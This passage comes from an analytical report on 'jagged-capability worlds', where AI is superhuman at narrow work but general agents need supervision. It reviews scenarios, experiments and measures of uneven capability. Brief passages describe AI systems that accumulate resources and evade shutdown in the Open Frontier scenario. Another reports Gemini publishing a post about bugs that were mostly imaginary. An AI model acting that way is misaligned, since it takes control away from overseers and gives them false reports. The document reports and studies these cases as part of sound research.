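# Jagged-capability worlds: superhuman narrow AI with unreliable general agents

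## What a jagged-capability world is

A jagged-capability world is a possible long-lasting situation in which AI does some kinds of work better than any human, but people cannot trust it to carry out open-ended tasks alone. The name comes from "jaggedness", which means that an AI system's strengths and weaknesses differ sharply from the human pattern, so tasks of similar difficulty for people differ in difficulty for the system. Researchers mostly use the word to describe a single system at a single moment. The scenario applies it to a whole society over decades, which is a much larger claim and may turn out to be false.

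Two events from 2025 and early 2026 illustrate jagged capability. AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, The Indian Express reported in April 2026.

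### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A model is the program that training produces. Most of the AI systems in the news are built on large language models, which are neural networks, programs that pass an input through many layers of simple mathematical operations. During training, the network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A second program then adjusts the network's parameters, the strengths of its internal connections, to make the correct word more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters. Further training, much of it on human ratings of the model's answers, enables the model to hold a conversation or write code. Melanie Mitchell, who explains this process in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), adds that the finished products are complex software systems and no longer just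 language models.

An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, with little or no human input between steps. It might search a set of files, run a program, read the error message and try again. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and the same model can perform quite differently in different harnesses. For this reason, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) separate a "model layer" from a "system layer" in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They compare bare models with unaided people, and acknowledge that this is a simplification because tools could change the performance of both. The system layer is what matters for this scenario, because a model's weakness no longer matters in practice if a better harness makes up for it.

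A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items for some ability. GSM-8K, for example, consists of over eight thousand elementary-school word problems. A high score can mislead. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tried did substantially worse when they added an irrelevant remark to such problems, such as that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were a bit smaller than average. Mitchell complains more generally that benchmarks usually record only the share of correct answers, which reveals little about how a system copes with small changes to the question.

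### Three conditions, and what happens without each

A world has to meet three conditions to count as a jagged-capability world:

1. AI exceeds the best humans at some valuable kinds of work.
2. People cannot leave AI alone with open-ended tasks.
3. Both of these hold for decades, because something keeps them in place.

The wording is fairly demanding. "The best humans" is a higher bar than the average adult or the average professional, and solving five problems out of six in a contest for school students would not meet it. The condition about leaving AI alone concerns trust more than raw ability. An agent might finish most of the open-ended tasks it is given and still need watching, if its failures are serious and nobody can predict where they will happen. Whether an agent can be left alone therefore depends partly on the stakes, and one that can sort holiday photographs unattended may not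 be reliable enough to run a payroll.

In a jagged-capability world, AI surpasses the best humans at some things that matter, so the people who supervise it have to judge some results that they could not have produced themselves. If AI never surpassed the best humans at anything that matters, it would be ordinary automation. Machines would take over routine work because they are cheap, and a competent person could check the output because the person would be better at the work than the machine.

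If people could instead leave AI alone with open-ended tasks, the result would be a world of capable general agents. These would be close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such agents could still be much better at mathematics than at interior design, but the difference would interest mainly specialists, because even the agents' weakest work would be good enough that no one would call in a human.

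Persistence is the hardest condition to check, because a jagged-capability world and a brief transition look the same to people living through the first few years. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they grant that it may be "merely an artifact of a particular moment in time" if a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself to overcome its deficits. The number of decades is a stipulation, but there is a reason to require more than a few years. Institutions adapt slowly (electric power took some 40 years to replace steam in factories), so a weakness that disappears in five years will be gone before most professions, firms and laws have adapted to it.

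The condition also requires "something" to keep the pattern in place, because without a cause, ten years of uneven capability would be no evidence that the eleventh would be uneven too. Possible causes, in training methods and elsewhere, need separate discussion. The condition doesn't require any *particular* weakness to last, though. AI could overcome one failing every year, and people would still have to supervise it closely as long as enough other failings remained.

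### Where the word comes from

The idea that different tasks are hard for machines than for people is much older than the term "jagged". The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to get adult-level performance from computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for a very long time, so people do both superbly and without noticing, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard because people are not yet good at it. By this reasoning, computers would do informational work and people would do physical work. Moravec wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that even if computing soon automated most informational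 needs, construction, repair, cleaning and transport would remain in human hands.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox. A test would rate a sample of tasks by how hard they are for people and for AI, then plot the two ratings against each other. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, because they are boring, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, because they make no progress worth reporting. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so their ratings show a strong negative correlation. Narayanan also points to computer vision, which was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013.

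This seems right as a criticism of Moravec's paradox as a law. It is a weaker objection to the idea of jaggedness, which holds only that human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty, not that the two are inversely related. But the point about selection also applies to jaggedness. People repeat the story of the car and the repair shop because it is funny, rather than the thousands of dull questions on which people and chatbots agree, so a collection of anecdotes can make a system look more jagged than it is. The case of vision also shows that a present weakness may not be permanent.

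The word "jagged" entered the discussion through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants at the individual-contributor level. Each was randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to use it. Roughly half of the consultants then developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps from brainstorming to a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of task well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the steps on average, worked 25.1% faster, and received clearly higher marks from human graders.

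The other half had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes that contained the crucial details. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful human guidance. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the instruction. Taken together, the two AI groups were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Graders who did not know the correct answer still rated the AI groups' recommendations as more coherent, at about 7 out of 10 compared with 5.9 for the group without AI. Wrong answers produced with AI were also rated more coherent than wrong answers produced without it.

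The researchers used this result to describe a "jagged technological frontier", a boundary around what AI can do that places some tasks inside and others of seemingly equal difficulty outside. The result applies to GPT-4 as of April 2023, and the 2026 journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* stresses that the frontier is not fixed and that a new model can bring any given task inside it. The paper also names its main limitation, which is that it tested only one task outside the frontier. Because the researchers designed that task to make the model fail, the experiment shows that such tasks existed within consultants' normal work, but not how common they were. It also does not directly test the three conditions, since GPT-4 did not outperform the best consultants and was not left to work alone. It does show that skilled people, working in their own field and with their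 bonuses partly at stake, could not see where the boundary was.

The phrase "jagged intelligence" came ten months later. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, used it on social media to describe the strange fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems yet stumble on very silly ones. His example was the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, which a model had just got wrong. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, records that Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultant study, replied within three minutes with a link to the paper. Karpathy answered that he was now doubting himself and might have come across it. His own contribution was to contrast the models with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities, he wrote, are highly correlated and grow together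 from birth to adulthood. In language models, some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, and it is not always obvious which is which.

### Hard cases

Read literally, the definition's three conditions would make the 1980s a jagged-capability world because of the pocket calculator. Calculators have been far better than any human at arithmetic for about half a century, arithmetic is valuable, and nobody can leave a calculator alone with an open-ended task. Mollick saw the problem in an April 2025 passage quoted by Willison (2025), where he noted that calculators could also be called superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. For Mollick, the difference is that current AI performs a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones that nobody specifically trained it for. He suggested the name "Jagged AGI" for such systems.

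That suggests the condition about leaving AI alone should apply only where general systems attempt open-ended work and often succeed, but people still cannot leave them to it. A calculator is not unreliable at drafting a contract, because it cannot draft one at all. This reading excludes the 1980s. It also captures the trouble with the scenario, which is that people may be tempted to hand work to systems they cannot leave alone.

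The conditions for a jagged-capability world describe all the AI a society has, so no single system has to meet all of them. Specialised systems can supply the superhuman part and general agents the unreliable part. A chess engine is superhuman in a closed domain with fully specified rules, and AI as Normal Technology warns against generalising from success in such domains to open ones like law or scientific research. An engine that beats every grandmaster is no evidence of whether an agent can run a department. But a society might have a few hundred engines of comparable strength, each for some valuable and well-defined job, alongside general agents that need constant checking. This should count as a jagged-capability world. Without the general agents, it would be ordinary automation with unusually good tools.

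Human experts can be uneven too. A brilliant but disorganised one may prove theorems that no colleague can follow, yet miss deadlines, lose grant forms and be unfit to manage a budget. Morris and colleagues accept that no one is equally good at everything, so they use whole populations as their baseline. On their account, jaggedness is a departure from the typical human distribution of abilities, and a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would be smooth. The expert's failings are familiar human ones, which colleagues have long practice in working around. More simply, someone else in the building can fill in the grant forms, but in a jagged-capability world no AI system reliably does the missing work, so a person has to do it.

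The last case is a general model that is weak only by comparison with its own strengths. Morris and colleagues give an example. They express a model's score as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and illustrate this with AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles. The newer model beats the human average on both tests, but the index they compute from such scores still rates it as jagged, because the index measures only the spread between them.

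So a system can be jagged without helping to make a jagged-capability world. The scenario depends on whether the system's capability floor, the level it reaches on the tasks it is worst at, is high enough for people to leave it unsupervised. If it is, being far better at other tasks does not make supervision necessary again. Two tests cannot show that Gemini 3 Pro had reached that point, because being somewhat better than the average person at visual puzzles is a long way from being fit to handle an open-ended task alone.

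## Earlier scenarios of strong but limited AI

Several writers have described futures in which AI becomes very strong and people still run things. Most of them were addressing other questions, such as how to make AI safe or what a government should plan for, so their scenarios only partly meet the three conditions. The scenarios differ most in why people stay in charge. In some, nobody knows how to build an agent that can handle open-ended work unsupervised. In others, somebody could build such an agent, or already has, but law, custom or caution keeps people from relying on it.

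Strictly, only scenarios in which AI is limited by inability fit the definition, because in a jagged-capability world people *cannot* leave AI to work unsupervised. A research breakthrough would end that inability, while a choice to limit AI ends when a government changes a law or a competitor decides to take the risk.

### Slow Burn and its neighbours

The closest match to a jagged-capability world is Slow Burn, one of five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The office wrote the scenarios so that government departments could test their policies, and scored each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including capability, security and adoption.

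In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 because computing power runs short, current designs reach their limits, and there is too little good data on specialised work. By 2030, AI systems outperform experts in domains where answers are easy to check, such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and they write nearly all code. They match a competent human assistant at well-defined tasks but are weak at open-ended tasks and at producing new insights, and they don't reliably retain skills they learn after deployment. Skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and sensitive judgements. Many office workers run several agents at once and check on them periodically instead of delegating fully.

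This clearly meets the condition about leaving AI alone. It nearly meets the one about beating the best humans, since outperforming experts is a slightly lower bar. The office leaves open whether Slow Burn would last. In its outlook to 2040, reliability and public trust may improve until organisations adapt, or the bottlenecks may persist and leave AI with a modest economic legacy, like that of office computing in the 1990s. The office also warns that a long slowdown could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough.

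Slow Burn has the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5, but even that score stands for systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The Government Office for Science therefore put something like a jagged-capability world at the bottom of its plausible range. Its older set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), drafted in 2023, had a lower bottom. The weakest future there was AI Disappoints, where AI improves somewhat but more slowly than many expected. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, from the same set, capable narrow systems automate work across many businesses, though without general agents alongside them, such systems would be ordinary automation. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has also mapped futures in which AI plateaus, which AI World summarises as a plateau at narrower applications.

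The 2026 set is more useful for separating the limits of AI's abilities from people's choices about how to use it, because the office wrote two scenarios at each of two capability levels. Open Frontier has the same capability score as Slow Burn and nearly the same description of what AI can do. But in Open Frontier, businesses often give AI systems significant access and autonomy, helped by cheap models that anyone can download and adapt. These businesses become considerably more productive, but operators occasionally lose control of systems, some of which then accumulate resources and evade shutdown.

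At the higher level, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does and complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks for social, legal and practical reasons, including a shortage of computing power. In Transformation Economy, firms remove people from most cognitive work.

People restrain agents both in Slow Burn, where agents are unreliable, and in Augmented Growth, where they are fairly reliable. They give agents autonomy in Open Frontier, even though agents there are unreliable, and in Transformation Economy, where they are fairly reliable. The amount of supervision in a society is therefore poor evidence of how much its AI needs. A visitor who saw office staff reviewing agents' work in 2030 could not tell from that alone whether the country was in Slow Burn or Augmented Growth. Also, if nobody grants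 agents autonomy, nobody builds up a record of how they perform unsupervised.

The Government Office for Science expects that the reasons for keeping people involved in the Augmented Growth scenario may stop applying to more and more occupations as society adapts. This would not require any technical change.

The office invented these scenarios, though, drawing on research and expert workshops. It did not estimate how likely they were, and it deliberately left out any intervention by the UK government. The scenarios in each pair also differ in other ways, such as the state of international relations. They show that capability and restraint can vary separately, but they are not evidence of which combination is likely.

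### Why build an agent at all?

Drexler (2019) made a much earlier argument for choice in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS, as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues goals in the world and keeps rewriting itself to become more intelligent. A service does a bounded job for someone. A translation service, for instance, takes in one text, produces another and then stops. A very good translation system might need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but it doesn't need to make plans about the future.

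The argument for CAIS goes roughly as follows:

1. Research and development in AI consists of separate tasks, such as devising training algorithms, designing chips and testing products.
2. AI will eventually be able to automate any human task, so it will be able to automate these.
3. Automated development can then supply new services on demand, including better services for developing services.
4. The whole collection therefore becomes general, even though no single system in it has to be.

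In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of workshop slides, Drexler wrote that comprehensive AI services (CAIS) would provide the generality expected of AGI. He expected people to want agents for particular purposes, and CAIS can produce them. But he denied that a self-transforming general agent would add much to what the services could already provide.

CAIS easily meets the condition about superhuman work but fails the other two. People in a CAIS world do without general agents because they gain little from them, whether or not the agents would be reliable. The services are also comprehensive, meaning that their range keeps growing until it approaches every task, so the gaps in what AI can do eventually close. Before then, CAIS might look very much like a jagged-capability world. Drexler expected fundamental innovations in AI to depend on human insight for some time.

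Most of the argument depends on the second step. If AI could automate every task that someone can specify and check, but not the open-ended ones, the rest of the argument would still imply a large and growing stock of superhuman services, with people deciding what to ask for and combining the results. That is a jagged-capability world, and it is probably the most useful idea in CAIS for this report.

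Drexler also thought that people would have little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. He wrote that fast reactions may justify giving up tactical control in markets and on battlefields, but that strategic decisions involve higher stakes and less hurry, and people can evaluate the advice before they act on it. It is doubtful, though, that people could evaluate advice that is better than any person could have produced. In Transformation Economy, the Government Office for Science imagines that people keep final approval of high-level strategy but override AI less and less often, so human influence erodes without anyone deciding to transfer control.

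The same office notes that AI has moved since 2023 from passive chatbots to increasingly autonomous agents. This is evidence against the view that there would be little demand for agents, but weaker evidence against CAIS, because an agent that spends a day on a defined programming job and then stops is still providing a service.

In August 2025, the Foresight Institute, a US non-profit, published *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenarios for 2035 that it offered as starting points for criticism, without predicting or endorsing either. One of them, the Tool AI pathway, explicitly starts from restraint. Its AI systems are powerful but controllable and have limited agency, and the outcome depends on what people choose to build. Such a world could exist even if reliable general agents were technically possible. But it would last only while nearly everyone able to build those agents declined to, which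 would be difficult to sustain if the agents were profitable.

### When reliability costs too much

Computing costs could produce a similar result without a ban or a technical barrier. *Five Worlds of AI*, published in 2023 by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sketches five extreme futures. In one, AI-Fizzle, the data and computing power that AI needs rise so steeply with performance and reliability that people remain the better option for most jobs. AI that is worth much more than it costs to build and run might always be a couple of decades away, as people say of nuclear fusion.

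A cost barrier falls between being unable to build reliable agents and choosing not to. Engineers might know how to make an agent reliable enough for payroll and still find that a payroll clerk is cheaper. Cost is also one of the few barriers proposed in these scenarios that could keep AI capabilities uneven for decades. However, AI-Fizzle includes little superhuman work. Its AI replaces or improves some fraction of jobs, and its overall impact is limited.

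Aaronson and Barak place superhuman AI in a different scenario, Futurama, where AI does many experts' tasks at a small fraction of the cost and surpasses people in some domains. People get used to this, as they got used to losing to computers at chess, and feel no more inferior to AI than to a car that outruns them. The essay does not explain why they keep using AI as a tool, which matters for the condition about leaving AI unsupervised. Some of Futurama's systems are so complex that careful users plan for them to act like adversaries and limit the damage they could do. Yet human negligence or malice causes the vast majority of failures, so Futurama's AI seems more trustworthy than the agents in Slow Burn.

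A jagged-capability world would combine the expert systems of Futurama with the expensive reliability of AI-Fizzle. Aaronson and Barak allow for mixtures of their worlds and for moves between them over time. Their AI-Dystopia starts from technical assumptions similar to those of Futurama but has mass surveillance, large job losses and a tiny elite that takes the gains, so people could not tell which of the two worlds to expect from AI's capabilities alone. Forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) at one point gave Futurama about 30% and AI-Dystopia about 26%.

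### Toner on the order in which abilities arrive

These scenarios all start from a given level of ability and describe what a society would do with it. Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk she gave in Berkeley in October 2025, is about how abilities arrive. Toner is the interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and a former member of OpenAI's board. Her central claim is that AI may keep improving while still failing in important ways.

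One of her examples comes from AI Village, a website where several models with access to computers pursue an assigned goal. When the goal was to sell merchandise, Google's Gemini managed to compete and then wrote a blog post about the technical bugs it had encountered, including an unresponsive button. All but one of the bugs were imaginary. Gemini had failed to click properly without realising it.

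Toner objects to extending a steady trend to its endpoint and then discussing only the endpoint. Some people, for example, expect a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do everything a human remote employee does, so that firms need not reorganise to use it. Others expect that once AI automates AI research, that research will fix whatever AI is still bad at. Her clearest example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*. It places OpenAI's GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 at an elementary-school pupil's and GPT-4 at a smart high-school student's, then continues the line to an automated AI researcher. She does not say that these people are wrong, and her argument is compatible with AI surpassing humans at most or all things in the long run, which may well happen.

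Toner used a simulation of fluid between a hot plate and a cold one to show what such forecasts leave out. In her account, anyone who knows some thermodynamics can predict that the temperature will even out, but long before it does, the fluid forms swirls, with intense hot and cold patches that last well into the mixing. She compared people living through the arrival of advanced AI to molecules in that fluid, because knowing the final average would do little to help them predict what is about to happen to them.

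She therefore wants researchers to ask in what order abilities will arrive, how far apart, and how heavily people will be able to use each one. Firms might scale up one ability 100,000-fold while another barely works. The order matters partly because it affects who gains power and who loses out early on, and these people then influence how AI develops. It also affects what to work on now. People in biodefence or AI safety research could reasonably wait for better tools if AI will soon be good at everything, but waiting is a mistake if AI stays uneven, because it may lag in those areas.

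Helen Toner also tentatively suggests that "centaurs", or teams of people and AI, may remain important for quite a long time because people can make up for AI's weak points. In the ChinaTalk interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), she said that full automation of complex jobs is unlikely while the frontier stays jagged. She would like more research on how such teams should work, and on what happens when people in powerful positions increasingly rely on AI for advice.

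In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, GPT-4 made consultants worse at the task that was beyond its capabilities, which is a reason for caution about centaurs, or human-AI teams. People can make up for an AI's weakness only if they notice it. These teams may persist because AI needs human help, even if the people in them are bad at providing it, which is an argument for the research Toner wants.

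Toner thinks a future of continued jaggedness could be disruptive, confusing and risky, and she added a note to the published talk for readers who might expect slow or uneventful progress. Scientists can use AI without anyone trying to make it fail, but armed forces and businesses exposed to the open web have to expect attacks on it, so neighbouring parts of the economy could change at very different speeds. New firms that build their work around AI could displace older ones that cannot reorganise. Open Frontier is also risky, although the Government Office for Science gave it the lowest capability score. It includes rogue systems and weeks-long automated cyberattacks.

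In the interview, Toner also said that jaggedness reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff, such as one in which an automated researcher achieves ten years of progress in six months, and that slower progress would give governments time to experiment and adapt. This is consistent with her warning, because a government could have years to respond rather than months and still respond badly.

She is least definite about how long the unevenness might last. She speaks of the next 5, 10 or 20 years, and told ChinaTalk that she is not certain jaggedness will persist, although her best guess is not that progress will be rapid and even. Twenty years of unevenness would qualify as a jagged-capability world, while five would be a turbulent transition to something else.

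The table compares the main scenarios with the three conditions.

| Scenario | Does AI beat the best humans at some work? | What stops people from leaving AI alone? | Does it last for decades? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn, Government Office for Science | Nearly: it beats experts where answers are easy to check | Mainly inability, plus law and public opinion | Open; the outlook to 2040 goes both ways |
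| Augmented Growth, Government Office for Science | Yes, or nearly: it far outperforms experts in some domains | Mainly choice, plus scarce computing power | Doubtful; restraint may fade |
| Comprehensive AI services, Drexler | Yes | Choice: general agents add little | No; services come to cover almost every task |
| Tool AI, Foresight Institute | AI is powerful; no set standard | Choice | The scenario runs to 2035 |
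| Futurama, Aaronson and Barak | Yes, in some domains | Unexplained | No end date |
| AI-Fizzle, Aaronson and Barak | Not a feature of the scenario | The cost of reliability | Possibly |
| Jagged transition, Toner | High peaks; no set standard | Inability, for as long as the weak points last | Perhaps 5 to 20 years |

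## Measuring how uneven a system is

The scenarios in the table describe AI's strengths and weaknesses in words. To check whether a real system fits one of them, someone has to choose a set of abilities, test the system on each, and put the results on a common scale. If a system scored 13 out of 15 in a mathematics competition and 41% on a set of visual puzzles, a reader would have to know how people do on the same tests to tell which result is more impressive.

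### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose a single number for unevenness, the jaggedness index J. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a list of tasks and a group of people for comparison, either typical adults or experts.
2. For each task, take the system's score x, subtract the people's average score μ, and divide by σ, the standard deviation of the people's scores. The result, z = (x − μ) / σ, is the number of standard deviations between the system and the human average.
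3. Clip extreme values. With a limit of 3, a z of 7 becomes 3 and a z of −5 becomes −3.
4. Take the standard deviation of the clipped scores across the tasks: J = √[(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²], where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the clipped scores.

A standard deviation describes how far values typically lie from their average. The second step uses it to measure how much people differ at one task, and the last step uses it to measure how much one system's results differ between tasks. J is 0 if the system is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at every task.

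In the example with Google's Gemini models, human contestants in AIME 2025 solved 6.24 of the 15 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 13.20, so its z is 6.96 / 3.5, or +1.99. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so the model's 41% gives a z of −1.02. The two z-scores average about 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from that average, so J is 1.50. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, so Gemini 3 Pro, at +2.29 and +0.47, has a J of 0.91. The index fell because the newer model improved by about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles and only 0.3 in mathematics.

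This example only illustrates the method. Morris and colleagues do not endorse these two benchmarks, and they leave the measurement of real models to future research. A different pair of tests could have shown Gemini becoming more jagged. The result also depends on the human comparison groups, which are experts for the mathematics score and a broader group for the puzzle score.

The tests also have ceilings. A system that answered every question correctly would still have a J of about 0.47, because it would score +2.50 in mathematics but only +1.57 on the puzzles. People already do fairly well on the puzzles, which leaves less room to score above them.

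Choosing which tasks to measure is harder than calculating the unevenness. Morris and colleagues discuss three kinds of list. Psychologists' categories of mental ability are few enough to fit on a chart, but a good score for memory or reasoning may not predict good work. Practical skills are easier to interpret, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them. A list based on what people use AI for would suit policymakers, but it would keep changing as AI changed the economy. Practical skills probably suit a jagged-capability world best, because such a world is defined by kinds of work.

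### Spread and floor

Clipping prevents one enormous score from dominating the index, and a task that no human can do at all from potentially making it infinite. But it also hides improvement above the limit. Suppose a system's unclipped scores are +4 at its best task and −1 at its worst, and its successor's are +9 and 0. The gap between best and worst grows from 5 to 9, but with a limit of 3, J falls from 2.0 to 1.5. This matters because a jagged-capability world requires AI to exceed the best humans at something, and scores above the limit count the same whether a system matches an exceptional person or is far better than anybody.

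J also does not measure a system's overall level of ability. A system that scores +3 and +1 on two tasks beats the human average on both and has a J of 1.0. A system that scores −1 and −3 is below average on both and also has a J of 1.0. A system that scores +2 and −1 has a J of 1.5, which would fall if the system became worse at its best task, even though that would be no reason to trust it more.

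J therefore cannot stand in for the capability floor, which determines whether people can leave an AI system unsupervised. That floor should be measured only on the tasks a job requires. Adding tests can lower a system's worst score but never raise it, and with enough tests any system will look very bad at something. A payroll agent has to read contracts, apply tax rules, notice duplicate payments and ask when an instruction is unclear, so a low score on keeping time to music should not count against it. A serious weakness in noticing duplicate payments, however, makes it unfit to work alone, however good it is at tax law. Even a good average score on every required task would not show how consistently the agent performs, so reliability has to be measured separately.

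Morris and colleagues use the floor to measure a system's general level, but recommend tracking the peaks too, since watching only the floor could miss a sudden, dangerous strength. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) goes further, arguing that worst-case performance is a lagging indicator because, if AI is very uneven, its average and best abilities will be far beyond people's by the time its weakest abilities match theirs. Coey accepts that the worst case matters where one failure can be catastrophic, but the best case matters more where one success is enough, as with a proof that is easy to check.

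This is a good objection to using the floor to forecast when AI will start to matter, but it doesn't show that people could leave a system unsupervised before its floor is high enough. Coey also wrote in May 2026 that the gap between best and worst was growing, with the floor still well below human level. That was a general observation, not based on a set of measurements. The Gemini example suggests the opposite, but two tests are too few to contradict it.

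### The AGI profile of 2025

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) published a broader profile in *A Definition of AGI*, though only for two models. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's results in different mental tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted human tests for each, and scored each out of 10, so a total of 100 would mean AGI.

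| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

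Both models scored zero for memory storage, meaning they could not retain new experiences, such as the plot of a draft novel a user had shared the day before. Both produced ideas fluently from what they had learned in training, but got none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts. GPT-5 also scored zero for visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating a shape.

Full marks in this profile represent the level of a proficient adult, so the table cannot show how far a system exceeds people. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that current AI is far smarter than well-educated people at some specific tasks, but GPT-5 would still score 10 for mathematics if its ability were higher. The profile is therefore useful evidence about a system's weakest abilities but almost none about superhuman ones.

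Whether a zero for memory matters in practice depends on the harness. Developers can feed a model its old conversations or a whole set of program files, or connect it to a search tool so that it relies less on its own recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends evaluating the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a bare model would not represent what people use. Whole-system results are closer to what an employer needs to know, though discounting workarounds may give earlier warning of where they will fail.

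The total of 57 is less informative than the individual scores in the table. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let points for speed offset a complete inability to retain anything. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90 but no long-term memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

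Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to correct the total by using the generalised mean, which for n scores is [(1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ]^(1/p). At p = 1 it is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p goes towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati considered the lowest score alone too crude, because it doesn't reflect progress in other areas, and instead averaged the results for every p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4's score dropped from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (one percentage point above the published total) to 24%.

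The direction of this change is convincing, but the exact figure isn't, because it depends on how zeros are handled. A true zero would make the mean zero whenever p is 0 or less, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth. At p = 0 this gives GPT-5 a score of 16%, but the same results would score about 32% with one thousandth. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. This is weak support, because the score and the puzzle results measure different things.

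Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose scoring a system separately on ten faculties instead of giving it a single total. The faculties include attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking. For each one, they would report the share of people the system outperforms in a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They then sort systems by their weakest faculty. A system below the human median in any faculty is likely to struggle in at least some real situations, and one above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many. Even then, they think a system needs testing on the actual work before anyone deploys it. Their example profiles are hypothetical, and they say attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition still lack good tests.

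The 2025 table is dated and has no official update. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a June paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, also uses the 2025 scores to conclude that the tested systems fall short, because the definition requires parity with humans across the whole profile. These scores don't show which of GPT-5's weaknesses newer models share. They are also rough, because people grade the answers by hand and may reasonably disagree.

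### When users cannot see the weak points

A profile summarises results that an examiner has collected, but a person at work usually has one task, a general impression of how good the system is, and no idea whether this task is one the system does badly. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, studies that situation mathematically and treats unevenness as a problem of missing information.

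In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each is a number, and the answers wander randomly along the line, so that neighbouring tasks usually have similar answers but even a small step can change the answer. The AI knows the correct answers at scattered points only. Between two of these it makes the best possible guess, which is to draw a straight line from one known answer to the next. The expected squared error of the guess is:

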